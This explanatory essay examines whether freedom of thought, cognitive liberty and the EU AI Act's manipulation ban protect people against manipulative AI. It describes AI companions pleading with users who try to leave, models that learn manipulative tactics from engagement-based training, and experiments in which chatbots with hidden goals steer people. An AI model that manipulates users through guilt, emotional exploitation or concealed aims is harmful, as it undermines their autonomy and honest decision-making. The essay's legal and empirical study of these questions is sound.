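# Freedom of thought and cognitive liberty as protections against manipulative AI

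## What the right to freedom of thought protects

Freedom of thought is the human right that protects what goes on inside a person's mind, rather than what the person says or does. It has been part of international human rights texts since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, nearly always alongside freedom of conscience and religion. For most of that time, lawyers concentrated on religion. They now pay more attention to thought itself because of technologies that infer what people think or try to influence it, such as advertising based on psychological profiles, search rankings and feeds that determine what people read, conversational AI systems, and devices that record or stimulate the brain. Some lawyers and ethicists want to use the existing right against such technologies. Others propose a newer right, cognitive liberty, which would give people control over their own mental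 processes.

The existing right to freedom of thought is attractive because, on the usual reading, states may never limit it, whereas they may limit free speech and privacy for good reasons. But nobody has settled what it covers, and courts have almost never applied it.

### Holding a thought and expressing it

Lawyers call a person's inner life of thought, conscience and belief the *forum internum*, and its outward expression the *forum externum*. Governments may regulate outward expression, for example by stopping a march against the monarchy if it would endanger public safety, but they may not forbid anyone to want the monarchy abolished.

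This division rests on the wording of two treaties. The first is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966. Article 18(1) begins: "Everyone shall have the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion." Article 18(2) forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief. Article 18(3) allows limits only on the freedom to *manifest* a religion or belief, and only where the law provides for them and they are necessary for public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others. Article 19(1) adds a right to hold opinions without interference. Article 4 lets states suspend many Covenant rights during a public emergency, but not those in Article 18.

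Article 9 of the second treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), has the same structure. It gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and allows limits only on the "freedom to manifest one's religion or beliefs" (European Court of Human Rights, *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights*, 2026).

Neither limitation clause mentions thought, and the right's absolute status is partly inferred from that omission. O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *The right to freedom of thought*, call this the dominant view among scholars and add that the drafting records support it. Roberts (2019), in *Reconceptualising the Place of the Forum Internum and Forum Externum*, challenges the idea that Article 9 cleanly separates an absolute inner right from a qualified outer one. The European text is also weaker on emergencies, because the ECHR's suspension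 clause, Article 15, does not include Article 9 among the rights that a state must always keep in force.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993) removed most of the doubt about how far the Covenant protects freedom of thought. The Committee is made up of independent experts who monitor the treaty, and its general comments are authoritative interpretations of the text. The Committee wrote that Article 18 permits no "limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought, that the right covers thoughts "on all matters", and that opinions under Article 19(1) have the same unconditional protection.

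With a qualified right such as privacy, a court asks whether the state interfered and, if so, whether the interference was lawful, necessary and proportionate. Police with a warrant may therefore read a suspect's letters. Freedom of thought is an absolute right, so the court asks only the first question. Any interference is unlawful, however useful the measure was. The outcome of a case therefore depends on what counts as a thought and what counts as interfering with it.

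International law does not define "thought". *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) is a report by Ahmed Shaheed, who was then UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. The rapporteur's reports are influential but not binding. Shaheed consulted lawyers, neuroscientists, faith leaders and technology companies, and found them divided. The legal scholar Nita Farahany told him that a thought is a product of the mind with "rich" or "substantive" content, which excludes emotions and preferences. Others replied that emotions are an integral part of thinking.

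How far protected thought extends outside the head is just as unclear. Some of the people Shaheed consulted would count diaries, search histories and the contents of a phone as thought. He warned that protecting such things absolutely would cause complications, including in the justice system. O'Callaghan and colleagues are more sympathetic to the idea. They draw on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who hold that a notebook or phone is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that would count as thinking inside the head. Someone who works through a decision by typing to a chatbot is a borderline case. The traditional view treats the messages as expression, which gets only the qualified protection of privacy and free speech. If Clark and Chalmers are right, at least some of the messages could be thought, and no state could ever justify inspecting them.

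### The four attributes

Shaheed's report to the General Assembly was the first attempt within the UN system to set out the right's full content. He identified four "possible attributes" of the right, some with much firmer legal support than others.

Freedom from forced disclosure has the clearest legal authority. The UN Human Rights Committee wrote in 1993 that "no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts". But the Committee derived this rule from Article 18(2) together with Article 17, which protects privacy, a qualified right.

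Shaheed describes freedom from punishment for one's thoughts as widely accepted. He extends it to thoughts that the authorities only infer, rightly or wrongly. This matters for AI because, according to reports he cites, Chinese authorities use "emotion detection" software to infer criminal states of mind. A state that punished someone based on such software could violate the right whether or not the software was accurate.

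The next attribute, protection from "impermissible alteration" of thought, is the most directly relevant to manipulative AI. The right cannot forbid all influence, because influence is part of ordinary life. Shaheed draws on the scholarly literature to distinguish coercion, modification and manipulation.

Coercion means force or threats that compel a person to act against their will. The ban on coercion is the only part of this attribute that rests on treaty text. Article 18(2) of the Covenant bans it for religion and belief, and the Human Rights Committee extends the same protection to people with non-religious beliefs. The Committee also counts nonviolent policies as coercion if they shut people out of schools, hospitals or jobs in order to change their beliefs. The Covenant's drafters agreed that the term did not cover "moral or intellectual persuasion".

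Modification means changing a person's thoughts by acting directly on the brain, for example with drugs or electrical stimulation. This can happen without the person noticing. Shaheed writes that modification "may" violate Article 18(1) when the person has not given free and informed consent.

Manipulation engages and controls a person's psychological processes, whereas modification bypasses them. Shaheed bases this category on "a growing body of legal scholarship" and suggests judging each case by factors such as consent, concealment, unequal power and harm. He also cites the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which in 2021 urged states to prohibit digital practices that manipulate children's freedom of thought, but he cites no court that has applied Article 18 to manipulation. A chatbot that talks a user into something neither threatens the user nor acts directly on the brain, so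 any claim against it would have to rely on the manipulation category, which has the least legal support of any part of this attribute.

The last attribute is an enabling environment for free thought, which includes access to information and an education that teaches critical thinking. Shaheed says it is uncertain what this would require of states. Some people he consulted feared that governments would use such a duty to justify propaganda and control over the media. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief on AI from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR), describes providing this environment as a "positive duty" of states and does not share Shaheed's hesitation, but a policy brief cannot create a legal obligation.

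### Two cases of forced change of belief

More than 100 national constitutions recognise freedom of thought, according to Shaheed, but international decisions on it are very rare. He found that, with one possible exception, the Human Rights Committee had never examined the right when people complained of a violation. In two cases it found a breach of freedom of expression and then decided it did not need to consider freedom of thought. The European record is similar. The European Court of Human Rights' guide to Article 9 runs to 117 pages, and its chapter headings deal almost entirely with religious matters such as clothing, diet, places of worship, and disputes between churches and their staff.

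The possible exception is the UN Human Rights Committee's *Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003). South Korean security agents arrested Kang, an opponent of the military government, in July 1985 and held him incommunicado for 36 days. He said they tortured him into confessing to espionage for North Korea. A court sentenced him to life in prison, and the prison service classed him as a communist under its "ideology conversion system". Prisoners who renounced their political opinions could expect better treatment and a better chance of parole. Kang denied being a communist, refused to convert, and spent 13 years in solitary confinement.

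The Committee found a violation of Articles 18(1) and 19(1), each read together with Article 26, which bans discrimination. It called the system coercive even though the system worked by offering inducements, and this finding is a useful precedent on influence that stops short of threats.

The Committee's decision comes closest to enforcing freedom of thought, but its reasoning treats the right as qualified rather than absolute. The Committee objected that South Korea had "failed to justify" the system as necessary for any of the purposes that Articles 18 and 19 allow, and concluded that the system restricted expression and the manifestation of belief. This necessity test applies to the forum externum. If freedom of thought is absolute and the state was trying to change what Kang thought, no justification would have been enough.

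The European counterpart is *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. In June 1984 police in Catalonia arrested members of a group that the authorities regarded as a sect. A judge ordered their release, but told the police to hand them to their families and suggest psychiatric care, which would be voluntary for adults. Officers instead drove the six applicants, all adults, to a hotel outside Barcelona. Minders watched them there for ten days, in rooms with boarded windows, and did not let them out at all for the first three. According to the applicants, a psychologist and a psychiatrist "deprogrammed" them at the request of a private anti-sect association.

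The case involved a clear attempt to change people's beliefs against their will. The Court ruled unanimously that Spain had violated Article 5(1), the right to liberty, and awarded each applicant 250,000 pesetas. Because the detention was at the core of the complaint, the Court saw no need to examine Article 9 separately, so the ruling did not change the law on freedom of thought.

### Companies and the state's duty to protect

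Both complaints had to be against states, because human rights treaties bind the governments that ratify them. A company that runs a chatbot is not a party to the Covenant or the ECHR, so a user cannot sue it before the Court in Strasbourg.

Protection from a company therefore depends on the state's duties. UN treaty bodies hold that states must respect rights by not violating them, protect people from violations by others, and take active steps to fulfil rights. Of these, the duty to protect is the one that could cover a technology firm's conduct. Companies' direct obligations are much weaker. Shaheed's recommendations to them rely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which, as O'Callaghan and colleagues point out, are soft law with no enforcement mechanism.

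*Riera Blume* gives some idea of how far the duty to protect extends. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Spain's argument that the families and the association alone were responsible for detaining the applicants, because the authorities had "at all times acquiesced" and the detention could not have happened without their active cooperation. But police officers had driven the applicants to the hotel and later questioned them there, which put the state much closer to the harm than a government that simply fails to regulate an app.

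A state's duty to protect a right from private parties is limited even when the right itself is absolute. The ECHR's ban on torture and inhuman treatment allows no exceptions, yet in *Z and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2001), a case about children whose parents severely neglected them, the Strasbourg court required the authorities only to take reasonable steps against ill-treatment they knew or should have known about. If judges took the same approach to freedom of thought, a person manipulated by an AI system would have to show that the system interfered with their thinking, that the state knew or should have known of the danger, and that the state failed to take reasonable measures.

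### Alegre's case for banning technologies

In *Freedom to Think* (2022), the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre tells a history that runs from Galileo to voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. She presents technology companies as the latest in a long line of powerful institutions that have tried to influence how people think. In her account, the right has three elements: freedom to keep one's thoughts private, freedom from having them manipulated, and freedom from being penalised for them. These correspond to the first three of Shaheed's attributes, but Alegre states freedom from manipulation as existing law, while Shaheed reports it as a position with growing academic support.

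She therefore concludes that freedom of thought cannot be weighed against the interests of companies and the public, as privacy and data protection can. If a technology manipulates thought or infers it in order to penalise people, she argues, no benefit can justify it. Since states must protect people from private interference as well as their own, they must prohibit such uses in every sphere. Her candidates for prohibition include software that infers emotions or personality, and political advertising tailored to a voter's psychological profile. Because proof of harm may arrive too late, she would also apply the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a plausible danger before the evidence is complete.

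The first step of this argument is sound. If a practice interferes with the forum internum, its usefulness cannot justify it, and a state may not engage in it. The further conclusion that states must ban companies from such practices is less secure, for the reason *Z and Others* illustrates. A ban may often be the most reasonable measure, but the absoluteness of the right does not by itself require one.

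A larger difficulty is deciding whether an interference has taken place. ODIHR summarises criteria that scholars have proposed for distinguishing situations that deserve absolute protection from those where the qualified protection of privacy is enough. They include the severity of the mental effects, the person's vulnerability, how much control they keep over their own thoughts, and the context. A court would consider much the same things when assessing whether an interference with privacy was proportionate. The weighing that Alegre hopes to avoid therefore still happens, but earlier, in defining what counts as an interference. Precaution also requires weighing, since the UNESCO definition she relies on calls for measures proportionate to the seriousness of the potential harm.

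In her court examples, too, judges protected people from profiling through rights that allow exceptions. In 2019 Spain's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let political parties collect data on voters' opinions. Shaheed also cites the ruling, as a sign that profiling voters threatens "ideological freedom", the Spanish constitution's nearest equivalent to freedom of thought. But the judges accepted that parties could process such data if the public interest required it and the law contained adequate safeguards. The next year a court in The Hague stopped a Dutch system that scored people for their risk of welfare fraud, relying on the right to private life.

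The argument from freedom of thought still supports banning practices that almost everyone already regards as bypassing judgement. Many countries outlawed subliminal advertising on television without waiting to learn whether it worked, and Alegre is right that they needed no balancing test to do so. The argument is much less useful for deciding how to treat a chatbot that flatters its users, or that remembers what worries them and brings it up at the right moment.

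O'Callaghan and colleagues, writing about Shaheed's report, give reasons to doubt that the right can yet offer so much protection. They find "no consensus on what the right protects, or how it can be used". They call absolute rights powerful but also potentially "blunt instruments", which may be why courts define them so carefully. A violation may be hard to detect, since nobody else can observe it and it may damage the victim's ability to report it. They also worry that an absolute right not to have one's thoughts impermissibly influenced would override another person's right to speak whenever the two conflict, and that a broad definition of manipulation could silence much legitimate persuasion. They still want to keep the right, and think a better-developed version could help courts interpret laws such as the EU's ban on manipulative AI.

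Shaheed encouraged the UN human rights system to clarify the right, including through a new general comment. O'Callaghan and colleagues wondered in 2023 whether there was any support for one. The Human Rights Committee had apparently not acted on Shaheed's call by 2025, when ODIHR still relied on the 1993 general comment as the authoritative interpretation of Article 18.

### Cognitive liberty

Cognitive liberty is a proposed right to control one's own mental processes, including freedom from unwanted interference with them. The term dates from around 2000, when the lawyer Richard Glen Boire and the neuroethicist Wrye Sententia, who founded the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics in California, used it to argue against drug prohibition and forced medication. Some submissions to Shaheed still describe it as a right to "control and alter" one's own thoughts, with psychoactive drugs if one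 chooses. People who invoke it against AI rely instead on the freedom from interference by others, which overlaps with Shaheed's ban on impermissible alteration. Some supporters read cognitive liberty into Article 18, while others, among them the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, propose it as one of several new rights over the mind. A separate right could be worded more clearly than Article 18, but it would at first lack the treaty basis that freedom of thought has, because neither the Covenant nor the ECHR mentions cognitive liberty.

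## How to tell manipulation by a chatbot from persuasion

If freedom of thought is absolute, how courts define manipulation matters a great deal. A definition that covered every attempt to change someone's mind would outlaw advertising, election campaigns and arguments between friends, while one limited to influence nobody could resist would give almost no protection.

The Covenant's drafters did not consider persuasion a form of coercion, but they left open where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Shaheed lists everyday influences that rarely raise human rights concerns, such as parents coaxing children to eat healthily, glossy advertisements, and government "nudges" towards organ donation.

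### A companion app that pleads with its user

In an invented case, a woman pays 40 euros a month for a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner. The company clearly labels it as an AI. The software infers from her messages that she is lonely. One evening she says goodbye, intending to cancel her subscription. The app replies that it will suffer without her, and she renews.

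Shaheed suggests four factors for judging such cases. The first is consent, which may be explicit or tacit but must be free and informed. The woman agreed to talk to an AI, and she may have wanted one that acts as if it misses her. The company could call that tacit consent, but agreeing to emotional conversation is different from agreeing that the company may use her loneliness to keep her paying. Unless someone told her the company would do this, her consent was not informed.

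To judge concealment, Shaheed asks whether a "reasonable person" would be aware of the intended influence. The woman knows she is talking to software and can see that the message is a plea to stay, but she cannot see that the software has inferred her loneliness, or whether the company trained it to keep departing customers. How much this matters depends on whether manipulation has to be hidden. Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, focuses on hidden influence that targets weaknesses in people's decision-making, but notes that the philosopher Michael Klenk does not think manipulation is always hidden. Ordinary experience supports Klenk, since people often recognise a guilt trip and give in anyway.

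The imbalance of power is easier to establish. The company controls what the app says and when, and it has information about her state of mind that she does not know it has. Shaheed also considers whether the person can easily change or appeal against the influence, and the app has no setting that lets her turn off its pleas. But she can close the app, so she is in a far stronger position than Yong-Joo Kang was in a South Korean prison.

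Commentators disagree about the last factor, harm. Some think that harm, intended or actual, separates manipulation from permissible influence. Others treat it only as an aggravating factor, and say that influence which undermines rational decision-making can impair freedom of thought even if the result is good. If harm is required, the woman's case is weak, because she pays 40 euros a month for a service that may comfort her. If harm is not required, the money hardly matters, because the app used her loneliness to overturn a decision she had made.

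A definition of manipulation that doesn't require harm fits freedom of thought better, since the right protects a person's thinking rather than their finances. The awkward consequence is that an app that used the same plea to stop someone from buying cigarettes would violate the same absolute right.

Overall, Shaheed's factors suggest that the app manipulated her. It could have used the same information more openly by reminding her that she had said the conversations helped in the evenings, stating the price, and telling her she could come back later. The company would still profit if she stayed, but she would have a reason to stay that she could assess and reject.

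Another judge could reasonably reach a different conclusion, because Shaheed does not say how many factors are enough. He calls the list non-exhaustive and expects each factor's weight to vary by case. For example, an imbalance of power might matter most when software filters what children see, while a complaint about a parent's influence might require proof of harm. This flexibility is sensible in a list of considerations, but it gives a company little warning of what it may not do.

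### Keese and Leiser's threshold

Keese and Leiser (2025), in *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference with the Right to Freedom of Thought*, propose a more demanding test. In their view the right protects mental autonomy, and online manipulation interferes with it only when it affects that autonomy "in a sufficiently global manner". They ask:

1. Was the attempted influence, or whoever was behind it, hidden?
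2. Did the target belong to a vulnerable group, or was there an imbalance of information or power?
3. Was the influence aimed at a thought with enough "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance", or at mental processes linked to core aspects of how the person runs their life?
4. How often did the influence occur, and for how long?

The phrase about cogency and seriousness is the European Court of Human Rights' test of whether a belief is substantial enough for Article 9 to protect. Here it excludes trivial matters, such as choosing between two brands of shampoo, from the protection of an absolute right. The list does not include harm.

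The companion app probably meets the second condition and partly meets the first, but it may well fail the third, because whether to keep a subscription is not a serious conviction. The woman's lawyer would have to argue that the app was influencing something larger, such as her choices about whom to be close to, and would have a better case if the app had sent her pleading messages every night for months. A chatbot that covertly steered her vote would meet the test much more easily.

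Keese and Leiser's threshold makes an absolute ban easier to defend, because most advertising falls below it. It is less suited to a practice that affects each person slightly but reaches millions. Their last question covers repetition, but only for the person targeted.

### Ienca and cognitive liberty

Ienca (2023), in *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation*, sets four requirements for manipulation: intention, an outcome that favours the influencer, a lack of transparency, and a violation of the person's autonomy. He uses "digital manipulation" to mean influence through digital technology that someone has intentionally designed to "bypass reason" and to benefit whoever processes the data, or a third party, at the expense of the person the data is about. This includes words and images, such as those in targeted advertising, and does not require direct action on the brain. The second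 requirement also resolves the cigarette example, since an app whose owner gains nothing from the plea would not be manipulating anyone.

Ienca concludes that manipulation through AI is not qualitatively different from manipulation between people, but that digital systems are more likely to get past a person's mental defences because they are pervasive, automatic and opaque. Faraoni illustrates what has changed with an example from the philosopher Daniel Susser. A cafeteria owner can influence some customers by putting the salad in front of the dessert, but cannot rearrange the counter for each person who walks in, whereas a website can change its layout for each visitor.

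Ienca presents digital manipulation as a violation of cognitive liberty. If people have a right to control their own mental processes, a system designed to get around their reasoning takes away some of that control. But a manipulative salesman does the same. If AI manipulation differs only in degree, either the salesman also violates cognitive liberty or the right forbids manipulation only above some threshold. Ienca's four requirements define manipulation, but they do not set that threshold.

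### Manipulation that nobody intended

Ienca's intention requirement is easy to meet if the company wrote the plea itself, but a chatbot's replies usually come from training. If the company rewarded its model for long conversations, the model could have learned to plead because lonely users responded to pleading, without anyone having decided to exploit them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that researchers lack an agreed definition of manipulation and reliable ways to measure it, so they cannot rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people in ways their designers never intended.

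In *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, Cheong (2024) does not require manipulation to be intentional, because a system shaped by data suppliers, developers and operators can have manipulative effects that none of them planned. Cheong defines AI manipulation as the "subtle and covert influence" that AI systems have on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. It typically works by exploiting biases or emotions, builds up over repeated conversations, and can affect many people at once.

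This closes a loophole, but it makes the definition very broad, because hardly anyone is fully aware of how a chatbot's wording and choice of facts affect them. Cheong's examples of AI influence include models that repeat gender stereotypes and an experiment with more than 1,500 participants in which a writing assistant's biased suggestions shifted opinions about social media. Cheong accepts that eliminating AI manipulation is unrealistic and proposes managing it through review boards and professional ethics rules for developers. That may be good policy, but it is hard to reconcile with a right that allows no exceptions.

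A middle position is to look at what a design is for. *Rethinking Manipulation*, a philosophical blog post, argues that an influence can be unintended without being accidental. For example, a subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, whatever any particular designer intended. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* also concludes that technology without intentions can manipulate people, but on the grounds that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it.

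A court would probably find function the most practical of these approaches. A judge could look at what the company rewarded in training and whether it kept the pleading replies after seeing that they reduced cancellations.

### Experiments on political persuasion

These definitions assume that it is possible to separate influence that evades judgement from influence that works through it. Experiments give some idea of which kind chatbots use.

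Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement on a 100-point scale against a control group that had no such conversation. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by 8.34 points, while those instructed to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

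Giving the models personal information about the user added only 0.43 points on average, which is some evidence against the fear of psychological profiling behind Alegre's proposed bans. But an earlier study by Matz and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

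So far this looks like effective argument, which the drafters wanted to leave alone. But Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Someone who changes their mind because of a false statistic has used their judgement, but on bad information. Akbulut and colleagues count deliberate deception as manipulation, but it is less clear whether a model is manipulating people when it makes more claims than it can get right.

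*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems now persuade people better than human experts do in written conversation. An effect of that size does not by itself show manipulation either, because good arguments can also be very persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured manipulative behaviour separately from its results. They distinguish the harm in the process, the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, from any harm in the outcome. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered questions about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some read information cards, while others talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics. With that instruction, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations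 contained a tactic such as an appeal to guilt or fear, compared with 8.8% without it.

The extra manipulation made no significant difference to people's beliefs about policy, although it had some effect in the other two areas. Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change of mind, but this may be because people who were already resisting prompted more such appeals. Still, the study shows that a chatbot can try to manipulate people with little effect. A right against having one's thoughts altered would not obviously cover a failed attempt to alter them, even if the attempt was wrong in itself.

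### Experiments on companion apps and disclosure

An appeal to guilt might work differently in companionship, which Akbulut and colleagues did not study. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied it in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, and one of the messages they tested is very close to the invented example. They first had an AI model play the user on six popular companion apps and recorded how each app responded to 200 goodbyes. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. On the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, none were, so companion apps do not have to behave this way.

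The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and receive one of six replies:

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| A hint that the companion had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

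The other three replies, which included pretending to grab the user's arm, also kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The needy plea had a fairly small effect on time, 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 1.02 for the hint. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after all five manipulative replies. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after one of these replies, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. This is better evidence of manipulation than anything in the political experiments, because the replies kept people in a conversation they were trying to end without giving them more enjoyment.

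The study measured how long people stayed and how many messages they sent, so it does not show that pleading sells subscriptions. In a further experiment, 1,137 people only read an exchange, and the needy plea made them more inclined to stop using the app (70 on a 100-point scale, against 46 for a neutral reply). The woman who renews may therefore be unusual, although a lonely person who has used an app for months might react differently from a stranger reading a transcript. The hint did not significantly increase people's desire to leave, so a company that followed these results would drop the plea and keep the hint.

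Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested what happens when a chatbot's manipulation is revealed. In their experiment, 488 people in the US asked for advice from a chatbot that had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. For about half of them, the screen began to flag the chatbot's tactics and hidden aims after its third reply. Participants rated a belief on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Among those who saw the flags, beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than among those who did not.

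Everyone in the experiment knew they were talking to an AI, but this did not protect the people who saw no flags. The label on the companion app would therefore matter little under Shaheed's concealment factor. Knowing the system's goal and methods does seem to help. But people who saw the flags also learned from them that the chatbot was manipulative, which may have led them to distrust everything it wrote. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to attach similar warnings to an honest chatbot.

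The flags were possible only because the researchers could read the chatbot's plan for each reply. When two of them tried to identify the tactics by reading 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier scored at most 0.11 against their judgements. A judge with only a transcript would face the same difficulty. Yet the two people who classified replies to goodbyes for De Freitas and colleagues agreed almost perfectly. A specific practice, such as pleading with a customer who is trying to leave, seems much easier to recognise than manipulation in general.

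## What the EU ban on manipulative AI forbids

The EU's ban on manipulative AI describes manipulation in general terms rather than listing specific practices, such as pleading with a departing customer. A requirement of significant harm narrows its scope. The ban is part of the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5 sets out the AI practices that are illegal in the EU, with manipulation and deception covered in point (1)(a) and the exploitation of vulnerable people in point (1)(b).

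Unlike the human rights treaties, the Act binds companies directly. It applies to providers, which put AI systems on the market, and to deployers, which use them in their work. A user therefore does not have to show that a state failed in its duty to protect her.

The most detailed explanation of the ban is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission lists freedom of thought among the rights that Article 5 of the AI Act aims to uphold, but it bases the ban on manipulation mainly on human dignity and individual autonomy. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

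### The conditions in Article 5(1)(a)

Point (a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
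4. The person therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The first draft of the ban covered only subliminal techniques, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of posts from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, for example by flashing images too quickly for a viewer to notice. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques.

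The European Commission defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, or that objectively aim to do so. They typically exploit biases or psychological vulnerabilities. The ban covers even influence that people notice but cannot resist. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation, so the ban can cover tactics that a model learned in training. The Commission exempts incidental manipulative behaviour if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

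Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A chatbot that sometimes gets facts wrong does not normally count as deceptive if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The European Commission is stricter when the provider intends the system for sensitive areas such as health or elections.

The idea of materially distorting behaviour comes from EU consumer law. An authority first asks how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. If the manipulation is highly personalised, the authority may instead look at its effect on a particular individual.

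### The companion app

The company that sells the lonely woman her companion app for 40 euros a month has clearly put an AI system on the market. The app's plea that it will suffer without her is probably a manipulative technique, because it uses her loneliness to overturn her decision to cancel. It is not subliminal, because she reads it. If the plea emerged from training, the company might call it incidental, but that defence would be weak if the company had noticed that pleading reduced cancellations and left it in place.

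The plea may also be deceptive, since the company has no evidence that its software can suffer. Labelling the app as an AI counts in the company's favour, but the European Commission accepts that a technique can still distort people's behaviour despite such a label.

It is harder to say whether the plea appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision. In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. She knew the price and that she could cancel, but not that the app had inferred her loneliness. The company could also cite the finding by De Freitas and colleagues that people who read a needy plea became more inclined to leave, which suggests that an average user would resist it. Her lawyer would reply that the app had tailored its plea to her, so the authority should consider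 its effect on her. The next condition is easier to meet, because she had intended to cancel.

The case very probably fails because the harm to her is too small. The renewal costs her 480 euros a year, and she can stop paying at any time. The European Commission suggests judging harm by its severity, duration and reversibility, the person's vulnerability, cumulative effects, and how many people it affects. But it says the effect on each individual must always be significant. If the same plea kept a million customers paying for a year, they would together spend 480 million euros, and the company might still not have broken the ban.

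Her lawyer could argue psychological harm instead. The European Commission's guidelines describe two companion apps. The first, an example of significant harm, uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages behaviour resembling addiction, and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The second has a human-like design that keeps users more engaged but is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency, so it falls outside the ban. Her case, with one renewal after one plea, looks more like the second.

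EU consumer law may protect her better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken, such as renewing a subscription. It does not require significant harm. But the company could again argue that an average user would resist the plea.

### If she spends her savings

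Suppose that the same plea leads her to spend her savings on the app. The claim is then much stronger, even though the technique has not changed. The European Commission counts financial loss and economic instability as harm, and says that long-lasting or irreversible harm typically meets the threshold. One of its examples is an AI system that steers older people towards deceptive investments that cost them their savings.

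The company could still argue that it could not have foreseen the loss. That would be difficult if it sold unlimited paid extras and could see how much each customer was spending, but easier if something it did not know about, such as a bereavement, had led her to spend so much. The guidelines set no threshold for a significant financial loss, so it is impossible to say at what loss between 40 euros and her life savings the app would become illegal.

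If freedom of thought protects people from manipulation whether or not it harms them, the two versions of her case are equally serious, because the app interfered with her thinking in the same way in both. The right and the ban also treat the app that pleads with someone not to buy cigarettes differently. The European Commission says the ban does not cover a very similar chatbot, even though it uses subliminal techniques, because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

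### Changed beliefs

Freedom of thought protects what people think, even when it doesn't affect the decisions that Article 5 protects. Suppose that over several months the app convinces the woman that her friends dislike her, but she goes on seeing them as before. Keese and Leiser would probably regard this as interference with freedom of thought, because it is repeated and concerns a central part of her life. But she has taken no decision that could be examined under point (a), and she may not have suffered significant harm.

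The Commission's interpretation of the ban is slightly broader than the text of the Act. The Commission says that impaired decision-making can include a distortion in how people form opinions and beliefs, and it counts damage to mental health as harm. If the woman cut herself off from her friends and became depressed, the ban could apply. But it probably doesn't cover a changed belief that leads to neither a decision nor significant harm.

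It is less clear whether the ban covers a chatbot that covertly steers someone's vote. The voter has taken a decision, but the main harms that the European Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a person can vote differently without suffering any of them. The Commission says that broader harm to society can compound these harms in some cases, but it does not say whether damage to an election would be enough without them.

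### Exploiting vulnerable people

Point (b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like point (a), it requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Unlike point (a), it does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It also does not require an impaired ability to make an informed decision because, according to the European Commission, these people are already less able to make such decisions and protect themselves.

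*Prohibited practices*, a web page on the ban by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, mistakenly repeats the conditions of point (a) under point (b), including the requirement of a particular technique. A company that relied on the page could wrongly conclude that openly exploiting a vulnerable person was legal.

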